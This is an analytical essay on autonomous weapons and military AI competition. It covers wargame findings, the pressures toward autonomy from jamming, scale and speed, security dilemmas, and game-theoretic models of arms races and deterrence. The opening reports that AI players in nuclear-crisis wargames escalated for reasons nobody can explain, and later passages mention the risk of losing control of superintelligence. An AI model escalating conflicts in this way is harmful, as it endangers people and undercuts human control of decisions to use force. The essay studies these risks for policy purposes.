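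Nobody has a settled explanation for these results. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame with AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear powers, and conclude in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that we don't know the source of the escalation. Payne suggests that models may have learned from Cold War writing that treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable, or that they may lack the fear that restrains people. Without an explanation, it is hard to say whether a system built for a different purpose would behave the same way.

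### Incidents, and reasons to expect less escalation

CNAS says that by 2021 drones had been involved in escalatory incidents in the East China Sea, the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. It described greater autonomy in drones as still to come, so these incidents are better evidence that drones cause friction in disputed areas than that their software starts fights. RAND adds that autonomous systems have attacked friendly or civilian targets by mistake, and suggests studying those cases for lessons about more advanced weapons. Encounters are likely to become more common. Breaking Defense reports that the United States and China both plan to fill the Pacific with uncrewed aircraft, boats and small submarines. A tabletop game by CNAS and the Hoover Institution led to a call for Washington to lead on rules for avoiding collisions.

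Autonomous weapons could also make some crises safer. People in danger may panic, or fire in anger after a friend's death. Altmann and Sauer report that some supporters think a machine could wait longer before returning fire, because it feels no fear or stress and has no instinct for self-preservation. The boats at the reef could have had a rule to absorb the first shot, withdraw and report. This would work if governments were willing to lose boats, which is easier when the boats are cheap. But a government that expects a swarm attack may not dare to program its own swarm to wait. Fear can also restrain people. Payne thinks intense fear shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev responded to the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

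Governments may tolerate the loss of a machine more easily than a death. If the missile at the reef had missed the coastguard ship, both governments could have treated the incident as an expensive accident. But leaders may also find it easier to order an attack on a machine. In RAND's game, attacks on uncrewed craft led within a few moves to the sinking of a crewed submarine. Altmann and Sauer say that other wargames have confirmed that uncrewed systems make leaders more willing to use force. Replacing crews with machines therefore seems much safer where no people are nearby than in crowded waters.

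Better surveillance could prevent some misjudgements. CNAS suggests that AI might make military power far easier to observe, so that governments could foresee how a war would go and avoid starting it. It also suggests that military power might become harder to observe, because more of a weapon's ability now lies in its software, which a rival can't photograph. Surveillance would do little during an exchange that lasts less than a minute, but it might help more afterwards if both governments could see the drifting net.

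RAND's findings offer some support for the optimistic view. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND thought that escalation was least likely when people made most of the decisions and most of the forces in the field were machines. Losing a machine gives a government less reason to retaliate, and people have a chance to stop and think. In the game, Japan and the United States came closest to this arrangement. But as a result they lost the initiative to China, which could decide when to escalate while they had to react.

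## Why do states build them all the same?

In RAND's wargame, the side that kept people in charge of its decisions spent most of its time reacting to the side that didn't. Few governments would choose to be in that position. They want weapons they can predict, but they also expect enemies who will jam their radios, outnumber their drones and perhaps fire before an officer can assess the threat. Each of these expectations pushes militaries towards autonomy, but some push them further than others.

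### Jamming

A remotely piloted drone needs a working radio link. Suppose an army sends ten of them at a column of tanks, jammers cut off seven on the final approach, and the other three all hit. Now suppose every drone has software that can finish the attack alone and hits a tank six times in ten. The seven that lost their link score about four more hits, which more than doubles the total. The software may also strike the wrong object one time in ten, or about twice in every three attacks. A commander who is short of shells and facing tanks may accept that. The software becomes more useful as the enemy jams more, so an army that defends itself by jamming gives its enemy a reason to build autonomous weapons.

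A drone that finishes an attack alone isn't necessarily an autonomous weapon, since its software may only keep it pointed at a tank that its pilot marked before the link failed. That is enough if jamming starts after the pilot has marked a target. If the link fails before the pilot has found one, the drone has to choose a target itself or return. Drones can also avoid radio jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, and both armies in Ukraine fly drones that do this, although the cable limits their range and can snag.

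Arbel and Tokson (2026) write in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an essay about AI policy, that Russia and Ukraine both deploy drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. They mention this in passing and don't say how often either army uses the capability. Such a drone may still fly most of its missions under a pilot's control.

### Scale

Cheap drones create a shortage of people to fly them. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the US Army announced a $1 billion initiative to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years. Each would cost roughly $2,900, probably much less than training and paying the person who flies it. In October 2026 Hegseth told the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army that the Pentagon would be dealing with hundreds of thousands of one-way attack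 systems that year and millions in later years.

If each drone needs a pilot, a force that launches 1,000 at once needs 1,000 pilots and enough radio channels for all of them. With one operator supervising 20 drones, it would need only 50 operators. But if all 20 drones find a possible target within the same five minutes, and each decision takes 30 seconds, the operator has ten minutes of work to do in five. Either some drones wait, the operator approves targets without properly looking, or the drones decide whether to attack without the operator.

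A military can use large numbers of drones without letting them attack autonomously. An army that uses up 340,000 drones over two years spreads the flights out, so soldiers can pilot most of them one at a time. Software can also take over the flying, spacing and route-finding while people still choose the targets. The pressure towards autonomous attack is strongest when a military wants many drones to arrive together, for example to overwhelm a fleet's defences.

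### Speed

In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, asked what America should do if its competitors "go to Terminators", meaning the killer robots of the films, and those machines turn out to decide faster, "even if they're bad" (quoted in Scharre, 2021, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*).

An example shows why this worried him. One side has a machine that decides in one second and is right 80% of the time, while the other has an officer who takes ten seconds and is right 95% of the time. If one good shot ends the fight, the machine wins 80% of these duels before the officer has decided. The officer can win only in the remaining 20%, and at 95% accuracy that comes to at most 19% of all duels. Either side would therefore want the machine, even if both would prefer that officers made the decisions on both sides.

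The result depends on seconds mattering. They matter to a ship under missile attack, which is why ships already have automatic guns, but hardly at all when a staff spends two days planning to bomb a bridge. Scharre thinks people and machines would make the best decisions together, and that speed is one clear advantage machines have. He sees the danger in extending machine control from the close defence of ships, bases and vehicles to broader areas of war. Some Chinese scholars have imagined that this could end in a battlefield "singularity", where combat moves faster than people can decide. Chen Hanghui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, was writing about AI changing the rules of war as early as 2016. American writers call a similar idea "hyperwar". Both are forecasts, but a planner who believes them has a reason to automate now.

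### The security dilemma

Jamming, scale and speed make autonomy useful to a state whatever its neighbours do. The neighbours' reactions add another reason to build it. A state fits its drones with target-finding software so that it can still defend its border under jamming. Planners in a neighbouring state see that these drones could now attack airfields they protect with jamming, so they order the same software. The first state then faces a threat that didn't exist when it started, and may be no safer than before. This is a security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond, even if none of them wants a war.

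The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known definition of the security dilemma in 1978. Scharre reports that Charles Glaser, another scholar of the subject, questions whether making a rival less secure is always bad for a state, since a frightened rival may be less likely to attack. But if the rival arms in response, both may end up spending more for the same balance of power, or fighting with more harmful weapons. Glaser argues that arming is still rational in some situations and that restraint serves a state better in others. Germany turned to chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained a significant military advantage.

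Autonomy probably makes the dilemma worse, because a rival can't see a weapon's software. When China paraded uncrewed combat aircraft and large uncrewed submarines through Beijing in September 2025, observers couldn't tell whether they wait for human approval before attacking. A cautious planner will assume that they don't, or that a software update could change that overnight. Chinese planners have the same problem with American drones.

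### Pressure to shorten testing

Fear of a rival can also shorten the time a military spends testing a weapon before fielding it. CNAS describes a possible self-fulfilling prophecy, in which countries rush out poorly tested AI systems because they expect others to do so first. An American commission on AI and national security predicted in 2021 that Russia and China would probably field systems tested less rigorously than American ones. Whether or not the prediction is right, an officer who believes it will find it harder to justify another six months of trials.

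The best-documented case of shortened testing did not involve an arms race. The V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. According to Scharre, government investigators found that schedule pressure had led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem called vortex ring state. Vortex ring state later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. Budget and career pressures can evidently shorten testing even without competition from China, so an agreement with China wouldn't remove the whole problem.

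Slow bureaucracy does not protect against faulty weapons either, because a military can be slow to start a programme and then skip the testing that would have caught the faults. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from first idea to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

Militaries also have a reason for caution, because soldiers don't want weapons that fail. Scharre notes that equipment designed to military specifications is often sturdier than the civilian version, though larger, heavier or harder to use. He thinks militaries might manage AI safety more or less satisfactorily if nobody were competing. But recent American statements lean towards speed. Arbel and Tokson quote an order by Hegseth on military AI, which declares that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means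 that AI doesn't do quite what people intend. According to Oliverio, Hegseth told officials in October 2026, "I want you to tell me which rules can be signed away", though he didn't say that he meant the rules on testing.

### A model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this worry mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Their model describes a race to build the first very powerful AI, but they wrote that it could apply to other races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

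Each of *n* teams has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses how safe to be, from *s* = 0 (no precautions) to *s* = 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. The larger μ is, the more skill decides the race and the less a team can gain by skimping on safety. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

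In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so this raises its expected payoff by ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway in 1 case out of *n*, and in those cases the trim only adds danger, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. More rivals lower this figure, because a team that is less likely to win has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous.

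Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own skill, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, the formulas produce these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

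Knowledge is dangerous in this model because teams can use it to judge when taking risks will help them win. A team that knows it is weak can see that it will lose the race if it is cautious. When all the skills are public, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. At full enmity, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

These results have exceptions. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. At μ = 10 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. When enmity and μ are both low, making every team's skill public can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

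Two differences between this race and real weapons programmes suggest that the pressure on militaries is weaker than in the model. The model has a single winner, whereas a country that fields a drone second still has a useful drone, so it has less reason to gamble on being first. Safety is also purely a handicap in the model, but some of the work that makes a real weapon safe, such as preventing it from attacking its own side, also makes it better at winning.

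Other differences, though, make the real race more dangerous than the model's. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in practice every state that fields an unsafe weapon adds to the danger. A faulty drone also does far less harm to its owner than the shared catastrophe would do to the model's teams, so the owner has less reason to be careful. And the model's race happens once, while militaries feel the pressure again with each new generation of weapons.

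The model also does not justify secrecy about safety. The harmful information is about skill, meaning how close each rival is to winning. Teams in the model have no way to show each other their precautions or agree on a minimum. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and making agreements to escape the worst outcomes, and warn that secrecy can get in the way of both.

### What the United States is trying to buy

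The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 is recent evidence of these pressures. It includes $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which develops and tests drones and the software that coordinates them. The group received $225.9 million in 2026, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) calculates the increase as 24,070%.

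That percentage is a poor guide to how fast spending on autonomy is growing. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings all the department's unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance, under coordinated oversight for the first time, so some of the increase is probably money that was previously budgeted under other headings. Much of the rest isn't for autonomous weapons. Oliverio breaks down $53.6 billion of it: $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems, $14.4 billion to defend against others' systems, $13.5 billion for logistics, $4.3 billion for institutional systems and staff, and $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy". Only the last item is clearly for machines making decisions together, and people will pilot many of the drones in the first.

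The group may not get the money either. All but $1 billion of the request depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by simple majority. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that Mitch McConnell, who chaired the Senate's defence spending panel, called a new reconciliation bill with defence money "not an option". Democrats then won both chambers in November and will take over the committees in January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* offers the group an additional $3 billion through the ordinary budget. That is a small fraction of the request, but 13 times what the group received in 2026. Congress had not settled the matter by mid-November.

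The Pentagon's priorities may be clearer from what it would give up for drones than from what it asks for. *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said in June that if reconciliation failed, the department would consider how many of its most sophisticated weapons it was willing to sacrifice for low-cost autonomous ones.

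The Pentagon has also resisted limits set by its suppliers. Early in 2026 it fell out with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, over contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that today's models weren't reliable enough to choose targets without people. The Pentagon said it didn't want to use them that way, but it wanted the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. The dispute is evidence that the Pentagon wanted to keep the option open, not that it was about to let a language model fire missiles. One would expect a government to keep such an option if it thinks a rival may later force it to use it.

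### Is it an arms race?

In 2021 CNAS thought that talk of an AI arms race was overblown. Military spending on AI was modest, and militaries seemed to be adopting it as a routine new technology, as they had computers and networks. Scharre applied Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which an arms race requires two or more roughly comparable countries whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, not for domestic reasons. Wallace took growth of 4 to 5% a year after inflation as normal and put arms races above 10%. AI did not come close to meeting this definition. One estimate for 2020 put American military spending on AI research at $5 billion, about 0.7% of the defence budget. In an interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and preferred to speak of an "adoption competition".

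The American request for 2027 no longer fits that description. The drone group's $54.6 billion alone would be 3.6% of a $1.5 trillion defence budget. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the administration also wants $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, which would bring the total to nearly 7%. That count is generous because it includes airframes, logistics and defences against drones. Counting only collaborative autonomy gives 0.3%. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the whole budget would be 42% larger than this year's, which would put it far above Wallace's threshold.

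The $1.5 trillion is only a request, however. If it is 42% more than this year's budget, this year's is about $1.06 trillion. The Senate committee's bill comes to nearly $1.1 trillion. The two totals may not cover the same programmes, but the increase looks ordinary. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls its figure the largest annual discretionary investment in defence in American history, adjusted for inflation, but says it is only 3.22% of GDP, well below the Cold War average.

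Wallace's definition also requires a second country. Beijing announced a 7.2% rise in its defence budget for 2025, which is faster than he considered normal but below his threshold. The published Chinese budget leaves out some military spending and doesn't show how much goes to autonomy, so outsiders can't apply his test properly. On current figures, "modest spending" no longer describes what Washington wants, though it may still describe what Congress approves. "Routine adoption" is harder to defend as a description of a department that talks of trading away its best weapons. But there isn't yet good evidence that two countries are driving up each other's budgets in the way Wallace meant.

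"Security dilemma" seems the better name, because it describes how each side's fear feeds the other's, however much they spend. It also doesn't imply a finish line. Arbel and Tokson argue that military AI has none, since discoveries leak and rivals soon copy them. They acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, as with stealth aircraft, but these depended on factories and know-how that are harder to copy than software.

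They also worry that calling the competition a race could turn it into one, because each government's talk of winning gives the other a reason to hurry. In 2021, Scharre advised governments to avoid claims of an AI arms race, in case rivals responded by cutting their testing. Hegseth has since said that military AI "is going to be a race" and that "speed wins".

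## Is this a prisoner's dilemma, and can the threat of retaliation solve it?

At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". He said they want responsible restrictions on the technology but don't want to limit themselves in comparison with their adversaries. About a third of the countries at the summit agreed to a declaration on military AI, but China and the United States did not, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026).

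In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both talk, and both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. If states face the same dilemma over autonomous weapons, a government would field them even if it were certain that its rival would not. Brekelmans described something weaker, a reluctance to be the only one held back. A government can feel that reluctance and still be happy to hold back for as long as its rival does. If that is the real situation, good evidence about the rival's behaviour might be enough for an agreement. In a true prisoner's dilemma, the agreement would also need a penalty for breaking it.

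### One model, three different games

A small model helps to show what the difference depends on. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Two equally strong states each decide whether to field an autonomous weapon. Mutual restraint counts as 0. A state that fields alone gains an advantage, *a*, and a state that is the only one to hold back loses *b*. Fielding costs *c*. Each state that fields also creates a danger, above all of a war that nobody chose, and this costs both states *e* on average. If both field, their advantages cancel out, which leaves each with the cost and twice the danger. The payoffs to either state are:

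| | Its rival holds back | Its rival fields |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 0 | −*b* − *e* |
| **It fields** | *a* − *c* − *e* | −*c* − 2*e* |

Let *a* be 4, *b* be 6 and *c* be 1, so that a state loses more by falling behind than it gains by being ahead. If, for example, each state would lose 100 points in an unintended war, then *e* = 1 means each state's weapons add one percentage point to the chance of such a war, and *e* = 4 means they add four.

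| Danger, *e* | Fields alone | Both hold back | Both field | Holds back alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −3 | −7 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | −9 | −10 | Assurance game |
| 6 | −3 | 0 | −13 | −12 | Holding back is always better |

When *e* is 1, a state gets 2 by fielding and 0 by holding back if its rival holds back. If the rival fields, the state gets −3 by fielding and −7 by holding back. Each state therefore does better by fielding whatever the other does, so both field and get −3, when both would have got 0 by holding back.

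When *e* is 4, fielding alone brings −1, so a state would rather hold back if its rival does. If the rival fields, fielding brings −9 and holding back brings −10, so the state would rather field too. Each state wants to match the other, which makes this an assurance game. It is also called a stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's that Jervis (1978) uses to explain it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. They all prefer stag to rabbit, but a hunter who doubts the others may still chase the rabbit. Jervis points out that saying so aloud makes things worse, because it gives the others a reason to doubt him.

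Whether a state does better by holding back depends on the probability *p* that its rival will also hold back. Its expected payoff is −10(1 − *p*) if it holds back and −*p* − 9(1 − *p*) if it fields the weapons, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If *e* were 3.5, the state would need to be 75% confident that its rival would hold back, and if *e* were 4.5, only 25%.

When *e* reaches 6, a state does best by holding back, whatever its rival does, because its own weapon would add more danger than protection. Even if the rival deploys, the state gets −12 by holding back and −13 by deploying too.

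The game changes at *e* = 3 (*a* − *c*) and again at *e* = 5 (*b* − *c*). On the scale above, these values correspond to weapons that add three and five percentage points to the chance of war. No wargame or simulation has measured the risk nearly that precisely, so two governments could read the same evidence and believe they are playing different games. If one puts *e* at 1, it will field the weapons whatever its rival does, and a rival that puts *e* at 4 and knows this will field them too. So both have to believe the weapons are dangerous, and each has to know that the other does. A government will struggle to convince its rival that it believes this, because a government that only wanted its rival disarmed would say the same. Records of actual accidents would probably persuade a rival more than speeches.

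Testing that cuts *e* from 4 to 1 makes every weapon safer, but it also turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. If the two states would have fielded the weapons anyway, their payoff improves from −9 to −3, but if they would have held back, they now end up fielding them and lose 3. This is hardly a reason to leave weapons unsafe, but it suggests that states should find it easier to give up unpredictable weapons than autonomous weapons in general. A state that gives up an untested drone and keeps a well-tested one loses little and has less to fear from a rival that cheats. Because *a* and *b* are both smaller, a smaller danger is enough to make restraint worthwhile.

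### Chicken, and the state that expects to win

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. The model produces chicken when *b* is below *c* + *e* and *a* is above it. If *b* and *e* are 1 and the other values stay the same, a state gets 2 from fielding alone, −2 from holding back alone, and −3 if both field. Each state then wants to do the opposite of what its rival does. This could happen if a state can shoot down its rival's drones cheaply but would still gain a good deal from its own, for instance because they spare its soldiers in a war against a third state. Each side then has a reason to field drones first, and publicly, so that the other's best response is to hold back.

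The game can also become chicken in another way, which exposes a weakness in the model. The model has so far assumed that each state's weapons are dangerous by themselves, but the fight at the reef took two patrols of autonomous boats. Suppose the danger arises only when both states field the weapons, and then takes 8 points from each. With *a*, *b* and *c* at their original values, fielding alone is worth 3, holding back alone −6, and both fielding −9. The danger is large, but it discourages only the second state from fielding, not the first.

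So the source of the danger matters as well as its size. A weapon that might sink a neutral ship or stray across a border is a risk even if only one side has it, so its owner has a reason to hold back. If the danger arises only when both sides' weapons interact, each government has a reason to want the other not to deploy them. Real weapons presumably carry both kinds of risk, and nobody knows in what proportions.

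Some governments may not want restraint at all. A state with better factories might expect to win an open race, and so value the outcome in which both field the weapons by 4 extra points. With *e* at 1, it would get 1 from the race and 0 from mutual restraint. Its rival couldn't deter it by threatening to race, and would have to offer it something else in return for restraint. If *e* rises above 1.5, even the likely winner does better with mutual restraint. Below that level, a state only has to expect to win to prefer a race, and both sides can expect to win at once, although at most one of them is right.

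Officials can also overlook restraint because nobody has listed it as an option. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compares what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia built one, and if both did, and it recommends building. It doesn't mention the possibility that neither would build.

### What papers on AI races assume

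Most recent game theory on AI models a race between countries to build general AI, not weapons. The race is to build either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most or all of the mental work that people do, or superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. The papers differ on whether this race is a prisoner's dilemma, and much of the difference comes from how they treat danger.

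*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma from a formula in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Making AI safe slows capability down, so each country cuts safety as far as it can. But the formula has no term for the harm that unsafe AI might do, which is like setting *e* to zero and more or less guarantees that countries will race. If the multiple is below 1, two countries that race at the same speed both become more secure according to the formula, so it can't explain why their race would be a bad outcome.

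*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race as one of two games, depending on how dangerous haste is. Suppose that reaching AGI first is worth 10 points and reaching it second is worth 2, and that a careful country has a one in four chance of beating a hasty one. A country that hurries while its rival is careful raises its chance of winning from one half to three quarters, which adds 2 points to its expected payoff. If haste creates a shared danger that lowers each country's expected payoff by less than 2 points, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger lowers it by more than 2, the race is a coordination game known as an assurance game, in which mutual caution is stable once both countries expect it.

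In their model, caution is never the best reply to a rival that hurries, however large the danger, because one country hurrying creates all of the danger and a second adds nothing to it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result from a related assumption. In its model, waiting does not make a catastrophe any less likely, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect a country's decision. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where fear of retaliation deters because a country can avoid the damage by not attacking. Suppose an attacker loses 10 by carrying out a first strike and another 100 if its rival retaliates. With a 50% chance of disarming the rival, it should strike only if success is worth more than 120. With a 10% chance, success would have to be worth more than 1,000.

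Autonomous weapons seem closer to the nuclear case on this point, at least for the dangers that one side's weapons create by themselves. A navy that leaves its armed boats in port can be sure they won't sink a ferry, even though it can't stop its rival's boats from doing so.

Others describe the race as an assurance game from the start. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls it a "trust dilemma". It argues that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as supporters of racing believe, racing is extremely dangerous because it raises the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the technology. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate during the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

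Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume: 4 for racing alone, 3 each if nobody races, 2 each if both race, and 0 for being left behind. They argue that a mutual race is much more dangerous than this implies, and lower its value from 2 to 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma after that change, because each side does better by racing whether the other races (1 rather than 0) or not (4 rather than 3). Their case against racing therefore also needs the claims that the winner may not gain as much as it hopes, and that a country which races makes its rival more likely to race. The second claim doesn't fit the one-off game, in which neither side's choice can affect the other's.

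The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, also allows one country to be ahead. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of losing control of superintelligence, and the harm from that disaster is expressed as a multiple of the value of a safe victory. If two countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, both race when the disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they play an assurance game, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a country is less tempted to race when it isn't sure it can win.

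A race can go wrong in a different way when one country is ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both countries behave alike, and disaster is twice as bad as victory is good. The leader then pauses whatever the other country does, while the country behind races whatever the leader does, because racing is its only real chance of winning. A limit on weapons could fail in the same way if a weaker state saw the stronger one's caution as an opportunity, although a drone race has no single prize to win.

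Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work for the Future of Life Institute, think a pause may be closer to countries' self-interest than people assume. They cite surveys, open letters from experts and the creation of AI safety institutes as signs that the perceived danger is rising. These signs all concern advanced AI in general, so we can't learn from them how defence ministries rate the danger of their own drones.

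Only one of the recent papers, *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), sets out autonomous weapons as a game, and it does so to test language models. The model is cast as the defence minister of a mid-sized state, negotiating with a rival over drones that can kill without human confirmation. The text describes fielding them alone as "my best outcome" and being the only one limited as the worst, so the scenario is a prisoner's dilemma by construction. Across 490 prisoner's dilemmas on various subjects, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the cooperative action 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%, which is evidence about the models and not about states. More relevantly, the researchers had another model judge which of six standard games fitted each of 604 AI risks, and the average risk fitted three.

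### Making it less costly to be cheated

Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited, *b* in the model, drove the security dilemma most strongly. A state that can survive being cheated has time to see what its rival does before it responds. He compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with stable politics, and it could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and felt it had to act early, which threatened those neighbours.

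With *e* at 4, lowering *b* from 6 to 5.5 reduces the trust a state needs from one half to one third, and once *b* is below 5 it needs none. In the prisoner's dilemma, with *e* at 1, lowering *b* is not enough. Halving it to 3 changes nothing, and below 2 the game becomes chicken. The temptation to field alone, *a*, must also fall below 2. Good defences against drones could lower both *a* and *b*, since guns and nets that protect a restrained state also reduce what its rival stands to gain by cheating. Jammers are a worse choice because they push the rival towards autonomy.

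However, too much safety can undermine cooperation. A state that nobody can hurt has little to lose if an agreement collapses, and other states will worry about what it might do from behind its defences. For Jervis, the best situation is one in which being cheated does a state little harm but a breakdown of cooperation harms it a lot.

The important factor is how vulnerable leaders feel. When American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Its advocates said that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two sides disagreed about the value of *b*, and neither could prove its figure.

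There is a similar debate about AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even AGI would let a country safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker could not test the strike in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and keep its systems off networks. If he is right about AGI, a nuclear power should be able to survive falling somewhat behind in drones, but states without nuclear weapons lack that protection. In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that leaders may act on what they believe a rival is about to achieve, even if it is technically unrealistic.

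### The threat of retaliation

In the game described so far, each state chooses only once. Real governments choose again every year and can base each choice on what the other side did the year before. Jervis notes that a rational player must defect in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, but not necessarily in one that repeats indefinitely.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with *e* at 1, each state could hold back for as long as the other does and, if the other ever fields the weapons, field them for good. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. If both states follow this rule, each gets 0 every year. A state that cheats gets 2 in the first year and −3 in every year after that.

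Whether cheating pays depends on how much the state cares about the future. The discount factor, δ, is what a point next year is worth today. Cheating brings 2 now, against later losses worth 3δ/(1 − δ), so the threat deters if

2 ≤ 3δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 2/5.

For the threat of retaliation to work, a government only has to value next year at 40% of this one, and most governments probably value it much more. The threat is also believable. Once a rival has fielded the weapons, a state gets −3 by fielding them too and −7 by holding back, so retaliating is in its own interest. In a game of chicken, the state would do better to back down, and a rival that knows this won't take the threat seriously.

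Cooperation is harder to sustain if the other side is slow to respond. If a state that cheats collects its 2 points for four years before anyone reacts, the condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 2/5, and the discount factor has to be at least about 0.80. A delay of two years would require about 0.63, and one of eight years about 0.89. Any agreement therefore depends heavily on how soon a state could notice a hidden change in a drone's software.

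The punishment also doesn't need to be permanent. If δ is 0.9 and the response comes after a year, one year of retaliatory fielding lowers the cheat's payoff by 2.7 points in present value, which outweighs its gain of 2. With a four-year delay, the punishment has to last five years.

### Why the threat may not work

The threat of retaliation deters cheating only if the states expect the game to continue. If both knew which year would be the last, both would cheat that year, because neither could be punished afterward. Knowing this, they would have no reason to hold back in the year before it either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so both would cheat from the start.

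War can end the repeated game at an unpredictable time. Suppose a government values next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's, but sees a 10% chance that war will end the agreement before then. Its effective discount factor is 0.81, which is barely enough to deter cheating if retaliation is delayed by four years. If the chance of war rises to 15%, the factor falls to about 0.77 and cheating becomes the better choice. Agreements of this kind are therefore weakest when war looks likely, which is also when unpredictable weapons would do the most harm.

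Elections can have a similar effect. Jervis observes that leaders cannot bind their successors, and Roussel and colleagues note that their model leaves out the four-year American presidential cycle. If a violation took four years to detect, a president who cared only about one term would receive all the gains and leave the punishment to a successor.

False alarms can also end an agreement that both sides are honoring. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that one side wrongly concludes that the other has cheated. Under the grim trigger, the agreement then has only about a 60% chance of lasting ten years, even if neither side ever cheats. Both sides also have less reason to comply, because the agreement will probably collapse at some point anyway. The agreement would survive mistakes better under a more forgiving rule, such as overlooking a first suspicious incident, or retaliating for a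 year and then stopping. But such a rule will sometimes forgive real cheating, because with autonomous weapons it can be very hard to tell cheating from a false alarm.

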